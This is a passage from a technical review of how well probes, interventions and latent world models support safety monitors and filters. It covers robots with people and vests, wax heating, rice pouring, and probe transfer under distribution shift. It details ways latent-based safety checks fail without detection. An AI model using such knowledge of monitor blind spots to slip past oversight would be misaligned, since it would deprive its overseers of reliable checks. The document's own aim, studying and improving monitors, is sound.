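The study used simple sentences and only four concepts. It tested steering only with features of sparse autoencoders, so the results don't show whether steering along a probe's direction would be more selective. They also don't show that the features are bad detectors, and detection is what matters for a monitor that only reads latents.

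### States that no input produces

Setting a feature to five times its maximum puts the model in a state that it probably never enters by itself, which may cause some of the side effects. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that the problem is common. If the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In language models, three widely used kinds of edit all produced states measurably different from natural ones.

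Such a departure is harmless in directions that the later layers don't use, but harmful if it activates a normally inactive part of the network, because the output may then confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with an extra training objective that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. In a test on a language model with seven billion parameters, this did not lower the accuracy of the edits. A simpler check in the software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far an edited state lies from the average natural state, relative to the usual spread, and marks distant states that have a large effect on the output as suspect.

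Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that interchange interventions use only values that occur for actual inputs. This rules out extreme values but not new combinations of values. In the network that computes "and", the failed swap produced the hidden values 0.45 and 0.5, each of which occurs for some input, but no input produces both together.

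A safety engineer may specifically want to test a new combination of latent values. Copying latent A from a frame with a vested person into an empty frame gives A = 1 and B = 0, the code for a person without a vest. This combination is rare in training but common at the new site. In a real model, though, hundreds of other latents would still encode an empty path, so a photograph of a person without a vest is the safer test whenever the engineers can take one.

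### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Like a probe, the search for the right part to swap can find what isn't there if the method is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied alignment maps, the invertible functions that rearrange a network's latents before a swap. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for this, but the theory allows any invertible function. They prove that with unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that every output can be reached from every layer.

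Their experiments went beyond the theorem to networks that can't do the task at all. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a nonlinear map, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, because the map had in effect learned the task itself. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores tracked the model's actual ability more closely.

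Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think that the model encodes the concept linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The same difficulty led Li and colleagues to require a simple readout, chosen in advance.

Testing whether the map generalises partly solves this problem. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its IIA was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The robot's engineers would therefore fit the map at one site, freeze it, and test swaps with frames from another site, including frames of people without vests.

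## Whether a concept can still be read from predicted latents

The probes, similarity scores and swaps described so far all use latents that an encoder computed from a real input. A controller that checks a safety rule before the robot moves cannot encode future frames, so it applies the readout to latents that the dynamics model predicts. A readout that is accurate on encoded latents can still be wrong on predicted ones.

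### What prediction adds to the error

Let zₖ be the latent that the encoder will compute k steps from now, ẑₖ the model's prediction of it, and cₖ the concept's true value at that time. The error of a readout g on the predicted latent has two parts:

g(ẑₖ) − cₖ = [ g(ẑₖ) − g(zₖ) ] + [ g(zₖ) − cₖ ]

An ordinary probe score measures only the second bracket. The first bracket tends to grow with the number of steps. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of dropping each person from its prediction at each step and never restores them. After 30 steps it will have lost about 45% of the people on average, even if the probe makes no mistakes on encoded latents.

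Predicted latents may also lie in regions where the readout had no training data. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) studied this with a chaotic equation whose exact solution could be computed. A decoder normally learns from latents that are at most one step away from an observation. Also training it on latents from long predictions kept forecasts within the error limit for 6.97 time units instead of 3.87, with the same number of parameters. Part of the gain came from predictions that drifted less, but the decoder also made smaller errors at the same amount of drift. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a decoder lost only a little quality on predicted latents, but it had already been exposed to such latents. Engineers can likewise include predicted latents when they fit a safety readout, as long as they freeze it afterwards.

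### Faithful world models and latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what it would take for predicted and encoded latents to agree. Let s be the state of the world, a the action, z the encoded latent and f̂ the learned dynamics. A latent world model is faithful if two conditions hold once it has received enough frames:

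1. f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. Predicting a step in latent space gives the same result as taking the real step and encoding what follows.
2. If two moments have the same latent, they have the same state. Distinct states therefore get distinct latents.

The second condition means that every fiber contains a single state. Most safety rules require less. For example, a filter for people can safely merge two states that differ only in wall colour.

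Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly the first condition holds over several steps. The researchers encode the start of a recorded episode, apply the learned dynamics H times with the recorded actions, and compare the result with the latent encoded from the real frames:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

The sums run over test episodes, and z̄_H is the average encoded latent at step H. A faithful model has an LRC of 1 at every horizon, and a model that always predicts the average has an LRC of 0. Because the formula pools all latents, those with more variance affect the LRC more. If "person ahead" explains 1% of the variance, a model that replaces this part of every prediction with the part's average can still have an LRC of 0.99.

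### High reward with inaccurate predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own latents, and a separate planner uses it afterwards. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and to bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Each model came in one version that received the simulator's true state and another that received images. The CartPole results after ten steps were:

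| Model | LRC with true state | LRC with images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| LeWM | 1.00 | 0.97 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images despite their low consistency. Given a single image plus the true velocities, TD-MPC2 earned 865 points, almost as many as the 878 it earned with the true state, but its LRC after 30 steps was only 0.05. LeWM made good short predictions but earned only 151 points from images, against 757 with the true state, because a swing-up takes longer than 30 steps and good short predictions are not enough to plan it.

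TD-MPC2 can do well with poor predictions because its controller plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of later reward. The researchers removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone. On CartPole, the version given the true state still reached about 900 points, while the version given images levelled off at about 400. A verifier that checks a safety rule on predicted latents relies on the same dynamics, so the controller's success is not evidence that the check is sound.

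The pattern also appeared in a single TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks using true states. Across these tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On most walking tasks, the model earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero.

Velocity explains part of the difference between images and true states. Probes recovered positions well from nearly all the models, but velocities less well, especially with images. When the researchers supplied the true velocities at the start of the prediction, TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC on CartPole rose from 0.30 to 0.81, but DreamerV3's fell from 0.64 to 0.38. A robot predicting whether a person will be ahead in 15 frames similarly needs to know how fast the person is walking. A probe for "person ahead" in the current frame does not test whether the latents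 contain that speed.

### A perfect probe and corrupted dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran CartPole without a learned model to separate the effect of the dynamics from that of the representation. The planner used the simulator, and the "latents" were the true state. They added random noise to the planner's transitions, up to half the usual scale of each variable. Reward fell along with LRC, but the probes' R² stayed at 1 because the probes read only the current state and the noise affected only the predictions. Prediction errors likewise cannot affect the score of any probe tested only on encoded latents.

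In a second setup, they passed the state through an invertible nonlinear function. Linear probes then did poorly even without noise, but nonlinear probes kept an R² of 1. Reward again fell as LRC fell. In a third setup, the transitions were exact but the encoder was noisy. LRC collapsed, while probe scores stayed high and reward could too. A low LRC can therefore come from small encoding errors that grow over many steps, so a low LRC alone doesn't show that the dynamics are wrong.

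Learned models can also predict a concept's effects wrongly even when a probe can read the concept accurately from their latents. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in drag, which slows a gliding object. A linear probe read the drag of gliding objects almost perfectly from one model's latents, yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. A linear probe recovered less information about drag from another model's latents, but that model's predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

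### High consistency without the concept

LRC can also mislead in the other direction, because latents that contain little are easy to predict. Suppose the encoder kept only the robot's wheel speed, which follows from the robot's actions. LRC could then be 1 at every horizon even though the latents contained nothing about people. This is a partial collapse. In a complete collapse, every frame gets the same latent, and the formula for LRC divides zero by zero.

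Training can push a model towards collapse because, as *No Gaussian Required* (2026) points out, the usual loss for predicting latents rewards shrinking the representation. Halving every latent cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving any prediction. Uniform shrinking doesn't affect LRC, which divides by the variance, but LRC doesn't penalise a model for dropping whatever is hard to predict.

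Developers therefore add a loss term that keeps the latents spread out. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing this term from LeWM. LeWM's planner scores each plan by the squared distance in latent space between the plan's predicted end and the goal. Normally the highest score in a set of random plans was 3 to 30 times the lowest. Without the term, the two differed by about 0.5%, so the scores barely distinguished the plans, and the success rate on Reacher fell from 82% to 11%.

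A model can lose a safety concept without collapsing in general. Mootz and colleagues trained a world model to predict its next latent in a maze where a ball had to avoid a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A safety filter on the world model's latents separated none of the pairs, although the block was visible in the images. A filter on a separate encoder trained on safety labels separated 86%.

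*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an extreme case. The task is to keep a cart with a pole on its track, but the encoder records only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the example's idealised physics, these evolve independently of where the cart is, so a latent model can predict them perfectly. Two runs that started with the cart in different states had identical latents throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that receives only the latents and actions can distinguish the two runs.

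LRC and state decoding therefore have to be interpreted together. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also combine them in one number, physical rollout consistency, by applying a frozen probe to the predicted latents and comparing its output with the true state H steps later. Across their models and tasks, this number had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LRC. They caution that it also includes errors the probe makes when predicted latents differ from those it was trained on. This is a drawback for research on world models, but the score should include those errors for a safety rule, which will use the same probe on the same kind of latents.

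### Wax and the estimation gap

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways in which observations can be inadequate for enforcing a safety rule. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is violating the rule now. In a prediction gap, they show a violation once it has happened but not in advance. In one task, a robot arm had to keep wax from overheating, and filming the wax with an ordinary camera left an estimation gap.

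They measure such gaps with normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the safety label Y that an observation X removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) ≥ 1 − (average of −log₂ p) / H(Y)

Here p is the probability that a linear probe on the encoded observation assigns to the correct label. The right-hand side is a lower bound because a better probe might extract more information. The second task in the table, pouring rice, used a touch sensor instead of an infrared camera.

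| Task and sensor | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, ordinary camera | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Wax, both | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rice, ordinary camera | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Rice, both | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An accuracy of 0.87 for wax sounds respectable, but the safety filter built on the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials. The two accuracies together show what is wrong. Let q be the share of overheated frames, a the share of these that the probe recognises, and b the share of safe frames that it gets right. Then, with the unrounded balanced accuracy,

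q · a + (1 − q) · b = 0.87 and (a + b) / 2 = 0.626

If 10% of frames are overheated, which is about the share of unsafe outcomes in the researchers' prediction test, the probe recognises 32% of overheated frames (a) and 93% of safe ones (b). A readout that always outputs "safe" would have a higher accuracy, 90%. As long as overheated frames are the minority, the two scores imply that the probe recognises between 25% and 38% of them. Normalised mutual information reveals this problem directly, because a constant readout scores 0 on it.

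### What the predictions revealed about the wax

The researchers' second test uses predicted latents. The model receives three time steps of a recorded trajectory and predicts 16 more from the recorded actions, and a classifier labels the outcome as safe or unsafe. The model with only the ordinary camera and the one with both cameras each recognised about four fifths of the unsafe outcomes, but the single-camera model wrongly predicted overheating in 17% of the safe ones, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one case, the single-camera model predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan off the hotplate.

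This fits the behaviour of the real arm. On average, the camera-only filter intervened before the wax reached the limit, but it usually chose an action that left the pan in place. If a model predicts that the wax will overheat whether or not the arm lifts the pan, the prediction gives the filter no basis for choosing to lift it.

Kim and colleagues then trained a third model, which took only ordinary images as input but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the normalised mutual information of its encoded images was 0.15, no better than before, so this score did not reflect the improvement. The researchers could not determine whether the benefit came from better latents or better dynamics. The new filter still couldn't estimate temperature well, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with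 an infrared camera.

Class imbalance affects the prediction test too. The third model reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the camera-only model. F1 here combines the share of safe cases that a classifier finds with the share of its "safe" answers that are right. Always answering "safe" would score 0.95, so the 20 successful lifts are much better evidence than the F1 score.

### Rice and the prediction gap

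In the second task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling more than five grains. The ordinary camera clearly shows a spill once it has happened, which is why the normalised mutual information was 0.96, but it doesn't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake only once.

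Even a test on predicted latents can miss such a gap if most of its cases are easy. Over 16 steps, the camera-only model classified 98.2% of the rice outcomes correctly and the model with touch 98.5%. Where the two disagreed, the model with touch was right in 75% of cases. The gap became obvious only when the researchers looked specifically at action sequences that led to a spill.

They left the rice models unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the robot refuses to pour. They set it by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of known failures. For each model, they recorded the highest spill probability it predicted before each of 50 real spills, then chose a threshold that would miss about 12% of spills. The robot with only a camera had to refuse whenever the predicted probability reached 2%, while the one with touch didn't have to refuse until it reached 24%.

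| Share of 50 trials in which the robot poured | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the two robots equally safe with a full bottle, but the camera-only robot still lacked information about how full the bottle was. It avoided tilting an empty bottle almost as much as a full one.

An average miss rate can also hide the fact that the latents lack a concept. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters to accept 2% of unsafe pushes. The filter on the world model's latents met this target overall, but it accepted 15% of the pushes that were unsafe because of the block. Similarly, a limit on all of the robot's collisions could hide a much higher rate of collisions with people.

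### A horizon for the tracking claim

For a rule that a controller checks on predictions, the tracking claim has to cover predicted latents at every step up to a horizon H:

for every e in E and every k from 0 to H: Pₑ( |g(ẑₖ) − cₖ| > τ ) ≤ δ

At k = 0 the latent is encoded, not predicted, and the formula reduces to the original claim. H depends on what the rule has to prevent. If the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop and its camera takes ten frames a second, H must be at least 15. Each step needs its own score, because an average over all 15 could hide failures in the last steps.

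These scores also need a baseline, and a simple one is persistence, which assumes that nothing changes. Suppose "person ahead" switches between true and false with a probability of 1% per frame. Repeating the current value is then right 99% of the time one step ahead and 87% of the time 15 steps ahead. A world model with 87% accuracy at step 15 is therefore no better than probing the current frame and assuming the value stays the same.

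The environments in E must now specify the robot's actions as well as its surroundings. A planner compares many action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which searches for situations where world models fail, warns that a probe that is accurate on ordinary states may not be accurate on every predicted latent the search encounters. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated their tests on trajectories from each model's own controller, LRC was no higher than with random actions in all but one case. Engineers should therefore score the readout on action sequences that the robot's planner proposes.

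In operation, each prediction can be checked against the next frame without labels. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the distance between the predicted latent and the latent encoded from the next frame to make a safety filter more cautious. In their simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The distance rose immediately, while a common alternative measure, the disagreement among several prediction networks, stayed low. But this check only detects errors in what the encoder retains, so with the encoder that keeps only the pole, the distance would stay at zero while the cart left the track.

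## Which scores predict behaviour on shifted data

The engineers know how their latents score at the training site and want to predict how well they will work at the next one. Any metric can help with this if high scores on ordinary data go with small readout errors on shifted data. Testing whether they do requires many models or readouts, because one high-scoring readout that stays accurate at a new site is weak evidence for the metric. Each model or readout needs a score from ordinary data and an error from shifted data, so that one can correlate the two.

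### Five test designs

| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out domain | Warehouses | A building site |
| Broken correlation | People and vests nearly always together | People and vests independent |
| Unseen combination | No people without vests | People without vests |
| Extrapolation | People 2 to 10 metres away | A person 50 centimetres away |
| Worst group | Any | Any, with a separate score for each group |

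A held-out domain is the most realistic test, but many things change at once, so a failure is hard to explain. Each of the next three designs changes one known thing.

Some unseen combinations are harder for a model than others. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two cases. In recombination-to-element, the training data lack one combination of all the factors, such as a person without a vest on the left, at night, in the rain. A model can often handle this by generalising from very similar frames. In recombination-to-range, the data lack every frame that combines certain values of a few factors, such as all frames of people without vests, whatever the light or weather.

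Worst-group accuracy needs no new site. Engineers sort the test frames into groups, here the four combinations of person and vest, and report the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of P( readout is right | g )

Latent B is right in 98% of training frames, but its worst-group accuracy is 0 because it is wrong about every unvested person. A version of latent A that errs in a random 5% of frames has a worst-group accuracy of 95%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so if a shift only changes how common the groups are, overall accuracy can't fall below the worst-group accuracy. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires vest labels and enough examples of each group. A thousand training frames contain about ten unvested people, and a readout that gets all ten right could still have an error rate of up to 26% in that group, at 95% confidence.

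*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) separates shifts that are new only to the readout from shifts that are also new to the encoder. This distinction applies to all the designs above. If the encoder was trained on cubes of eight colours, including blue, and the readout only on red cubes, a blue cube is new only to the readout, while a cube in a ninth colour is new to both. Robots at a new site usually face shifts that are new to both.

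### Why the probe has to stay frozen

In the vest example, a probe refitted at the new site could score 95% by switching to the imperfect latent A, but the robot will run the old probe, which scores 50% there.

The gap can be just as wide in real robot models. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The model learned ten simulated tasks one after another while rehearsing examples of the earlier ones. The researchers altered the scenes in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera angle and the wording of the instructions. They fitted linear probes for the positions of the gripper and the object it handled. They then compared the scores of probes fitted and tested on ordinary scenes, probes fitted on ordinary scenes and tested on altered ones, and probes fitted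 and tested on altered scenes.

The transferred probe did worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. Its median R² for the object was −1.32 on the features that combine images and language, and −3.33 on those closest to the arm's movements. An R² of −1.32 means the squared error was 2.3 times what always guessing the object's average position would give. Fitting probes on the altered scenes restored accuracy in most cases, though usually not to the original level.

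So the positions were still largely readable in the altered scenes, but not by a probe trained on the ordinary scenes. The study covers one model and one training run. Its probes had no penalty on large weights, and adding one might have helped them transfer better.

### Equal scores, different failures

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, come closest to directly testing whether probe scores predict behaviour on shifted data. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict from a language model's internal features whether its answer is reliable. The concept is "this answer is correct", and the shift comes from the choice of training data. In the easiest setting, they trained and tested the probe on the same dataset. In the hardest, they trained it on a single dataset from a different task, such as summarisation when the test was question answering.

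Their score removes answers in order from most to least uncertain and tracks the average quality of those that remain. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one, and negative for one worse than random. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets with short answers.

| Method | Same dataset | Several other datasets, both tasks | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
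|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe and the attention-based probe perform equally well on familiar data. In the last column, the middle-layer probe is still somewhat useful, but the attention-based probe does worse than guessing.

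The researchers compared eleven probe methods, including some that combine a probe with the model's own probability. Rank correlations calculated from their published scores show how well the first column predicts the order of the methods in the others. For the mildest shift, the correlation is 0.13 for Llama and 0.57 for a second model, Gemma-2-9B. For the last column, it is −0.13 and −0.10. These figures are rough because there are only eleven methods, but they don't support choosing a probe by its score on familiar data if the task may change.

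The method in the last row of the table needs no training, so changing the training data can't make it worse. On short answers under shift, only one probe method beat it, by 0.02 in one setting. On long answers it was useless, but the probes were little better once the data changed. The middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

Linear probes refitted on each dataset still worked. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the model still encodes information about correctness after the shift, but in a different way. Part of a measured loss under shift can also come from how answers are labelled as correct. In the hardest setting, the middle-layer probe kept 66% of its original score when another language model judged the answers, but 51% with the automatic measure of factual consistency used for the table.

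### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found a frozen probe that held up better. Their prompts assign tasks to eight people or things, add a stretch of distracting text, and then ask for the task of one of them. Language models often name the wrong task. A linear probe on the hidden state can sometimes name the right one, so the researchers use disagreement between probe and model as a warning:

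c = probe's confidence if probe and model agree, and minus that confidence if they disagree

The advantage of c is its AUC for separating right from wrong answers, minus the AUC of the model's own confidence. On ordinary prompts, this advantage averaged 0.079 over 16 models. For six models, the probe was then frozen and the prompts were changed.

| Prompts | Average advantage in AUC | Models with an advantage |
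|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New names and tasks | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New kind of distracting text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| New amount of distraction | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New names and new text | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New amount and new text | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

Over the three single shifts, the average advantage was 0.100, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.136. OLMoE-1B-7B, the model that lost its advantage under both stacked shifts, also had the smallest advantage to begin with. In this study, the ordinary score predicted the average advantage under single shifts well, with a rank correlation of 0.89, although six models is a very small sample.

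The prompts kept the same form throughout, which probably explains much of the contrast with the uncertainty probes. The measure is also less strict, because the probe's advantage over the model's confidence can stay at 0.100 while both detectors get worse. The tracking claim requires a bound on the probe's errors, which a steady advantage doesn't provide.

### How similar two probes are on the new data

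Another approach compares the frozen probe with the probe that one would have fitted on the shifted data. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors u and v. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the shifted data:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √( uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv )

Mahalanobis similarity, with Σ computed on the shifted data, is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on that data. In the vest example, suppose one probe reads latent A and the other reads latent B. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0 at both sites. Their Mahalanobis similarity is 0.96 if Σ comes from the training site and 0 if it comes from the new site.

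The researchers tested this on three language models and 24 datasets: ten about truthfulness, six about gender and eight from general language benchmarks. For each pair of datasets, they fitted a probe on one and measured its AUC on the other. A linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 93% of the variance in this AUC in every condition, while a linear fit on ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%.

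They also explain the near-straight line. Let s be the distance between the probe's average outputs for the two classes, divided by the spread within a class. If the outputs in each class follow a bell curve, both classes are equally common, and the best possible probe separates them very well, then

AUC = Φ( s/√2 ) and MCS ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both curves are S-shaped in s and flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79.

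When the assumptions fail, the points no longer fall on a single straight line. In simulations, the share of variance the line explained dropped to 84% when the classes were unbalanced to varying degrees, and to 67% when they were hard to separate. Class imbalance matters here because people are rare in many robots' camera frames.

A more basic limitation of the similarity as a forecast is that fitting the second probe requires labelled data from the shifted distribution. Anyone with those labels can test the frozen probe directly. The measure does help explain why a probe transfers, and Ying and colleagues suggest that a reference probe fitted without labels could one day make real prediction possible. Even then, it would predict AUC, which, like correlation, doesn't show whether a frozen threshold is still right.

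### Disentanglement on a robot finger

The largest studies of whether scores predict behaviour on shifted data concern disentanglement. Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 variational autoencoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, with seven known factors: three joint angles and the cube's two coordinates, rotation and colour. They fitted readouts to predict the factors, then tested them without refitting on cubes of other colours and on real photographs. They excluded colour from the error measure.

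When the shifted data were new only to the readout, more disentangled representations had lower errors. The correlation was strong for readouts made of decision trees and mild for small neural networks. This makes sense because each split in a tree uses a single latent, while a network can undo a mixture of latents. When the colours were also new to the encoder, the correlation was weaker, and on real photographs it was minor at best. Adding noise to the encoder's training images made more difference in these harder cases, but none when the shifted data were new only to the readout.

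In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested which scores predict a robot's behaviour. They used 240 representations of the same scene to train 11,520 control policies to reach for a cube or push it. The training cubes came in four colours. They then tested the policies with other colours, with a sphere in place of the cube, and on the real robot.

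In the reaching task, the ordinary accuracy of a small neural-network readout correlated with reward on colours the encoder had seen in training, but it did not reliably predict reward on colours new to the encoder. Disentanglement correlated only weakly with reward on the familiar colours and not at all on the new ones. Even the weak correlation disappeared among representations with similar readout accuracy. More disentangled representations had earned more reward only because their factors were also easier to read out.

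The error of a frozen readout did predict reward under both kinds of shift when it was measured on images with the same kind of shift. The correlation was stronger when the colours were new to the encoder, where the ordinary scores failed. Across 960 reaching policies on the real robot, readout error on real photographs predicted success especially well. Readout error on new simulated colours also correlated with success on the robot, so error under one shift gave some information about performance under another. The cube's position and rotation accounted for most of the correlation, so an average over all factors includes some that hardly matter to the task.

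The researchers then picked 50 policies with good scores on real photographs and tried them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. They did not run the same test on policies with poor scores, so this figure shows only that good policies exist. The evidence that the scores predict behaviour is the correlation. The readout test is practical because it needs only a few labelled images and little computing. Training one reaching policy took about a thousand times as much computing as fitting a readout.

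### Combinations that the encoder has never seen

One argument for disentanglement is that a model with separate latents for shape and position should be able to represent a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training three families of autoencoder on two sets of artificial images, leaving some images out, and testing whether the models could reproduce them. Every model succeeded when one combination of all the factors was missing. All failed when a whole range of combinations was missing, such as all squares on the right-hand side (recombination-to-range), or when a factor took values outside its training range (extrapolation). The degree of disentanglement made no difference. A decoder that received the true factors as its latents also failed.

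Reproducing an image is harder than reading a concept, and those failures could have come from the decoder, which a safety readout does not use. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore examined the latents themselves. They trained models so disentangled that most alignment scores exceeded 0.95, and again left out squares on the right. The encoder placed the unseen squares in the wrong part of the latent space, overlapping with shapes it had seen in training. The reconstructions typically had the correct position but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse. A frozen readout of position would still have worked after this shift, but a readout of shape would not, although both latents had excellent scores. On photographs and renderings of real objects, the displacement was smaller, but the latents became more variable.

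The same paper summarises a study by Schott and colleagues of 17 learning approaches. The approaches had moderate success on some artificial images but did much worse on more realistic images and harder splits.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, found that standard disentanglement scores can miss entanglement between two correlated factors. They trained 4,260 models, most of them on images in which two factors were correlated. With the strongest correlation, between object size and viewing angle, the two factors had an average entanglement score of 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for other pairs. The standard scores missed this because they cover all factors, and most were still separate. An engineer worried that a model entangles people with vests would therefore need the score for that pair.

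Yet when the researchers examined one of these models, which mixed size and angle, on combinations of the two that never occurred in training, its latents continued the pattern of the training data in an orderly way, and it reproduced the images. The highly disentangled models with squares and ellipses did not handle new combinations. Montero and colleagues suspect that success depends largely on how the factors combine in the image. The failures they found all involved shape, which changes an image less predictably than size does. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still describes the evidence as divided, with some studies finding no necessary link between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation and others finding a benefit in specific settings.

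### More concepts than latents

Work from 2026 explains one way a linear probe can fail on a new combination of concepts even if the model encodes each concept in a fixed direction. Suppose two latents hold three concepts. A person adds (1, 0) to the latents, a vest adds (0, 1), and a forklift adds (−1, −1). Every training frame shows either a person with a vest, which gives (1, 1), or a vest next to a forklift, which gives (−1, 0). The readout "person if the first latent is above 0" is right on all of these frames. But a person next to a forklift gives (0, −1), so the readout misses the person.

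The information is still there, because a person and a forklift are the only set of up to two concepts whose directions add up to (0, −1). Sparse coding finds this set by running a search for each frame. It needs the list of directions but no probe fitted to training combinations.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran this experiment with 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts, only a few of them active at once. They trained each method on some combinations of concepts and tested it on others. Sparse coding predicted the label for unseen combinations with about 0.97 accuracy when given the true directions, however many concepts there were. When it used directions learned from the data, its accuracy was 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were many more concepts.

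Sparse autoencoders, which use a fixed encoder instead of the search, did not consistently outperform probes on the raw latents. Replacing the encoder with a proper search didn't help either, because the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

In these results, the method with the higher mean correlation coefficient (MCC) predicted the label less well on shifted data. With 10,000 concepts, sparse coding with the learned list had an MCC of about 0.3, while linear recovery of the concepts scored below 0.1. The linear probe still predicted the label better on unseen combinations, since a method can recover most concepts badly but recover the one that determines the label well enough to use it.

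On real language models, sparse coding was slightly more accurate than the other methods. In Gemma-2-2B, its average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for sparse autoencoders. But these tests used familiar combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations, so nobody can yet say whether the differences on artificial data carry over to natural text.

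### Similarity measures and accuracy under shift

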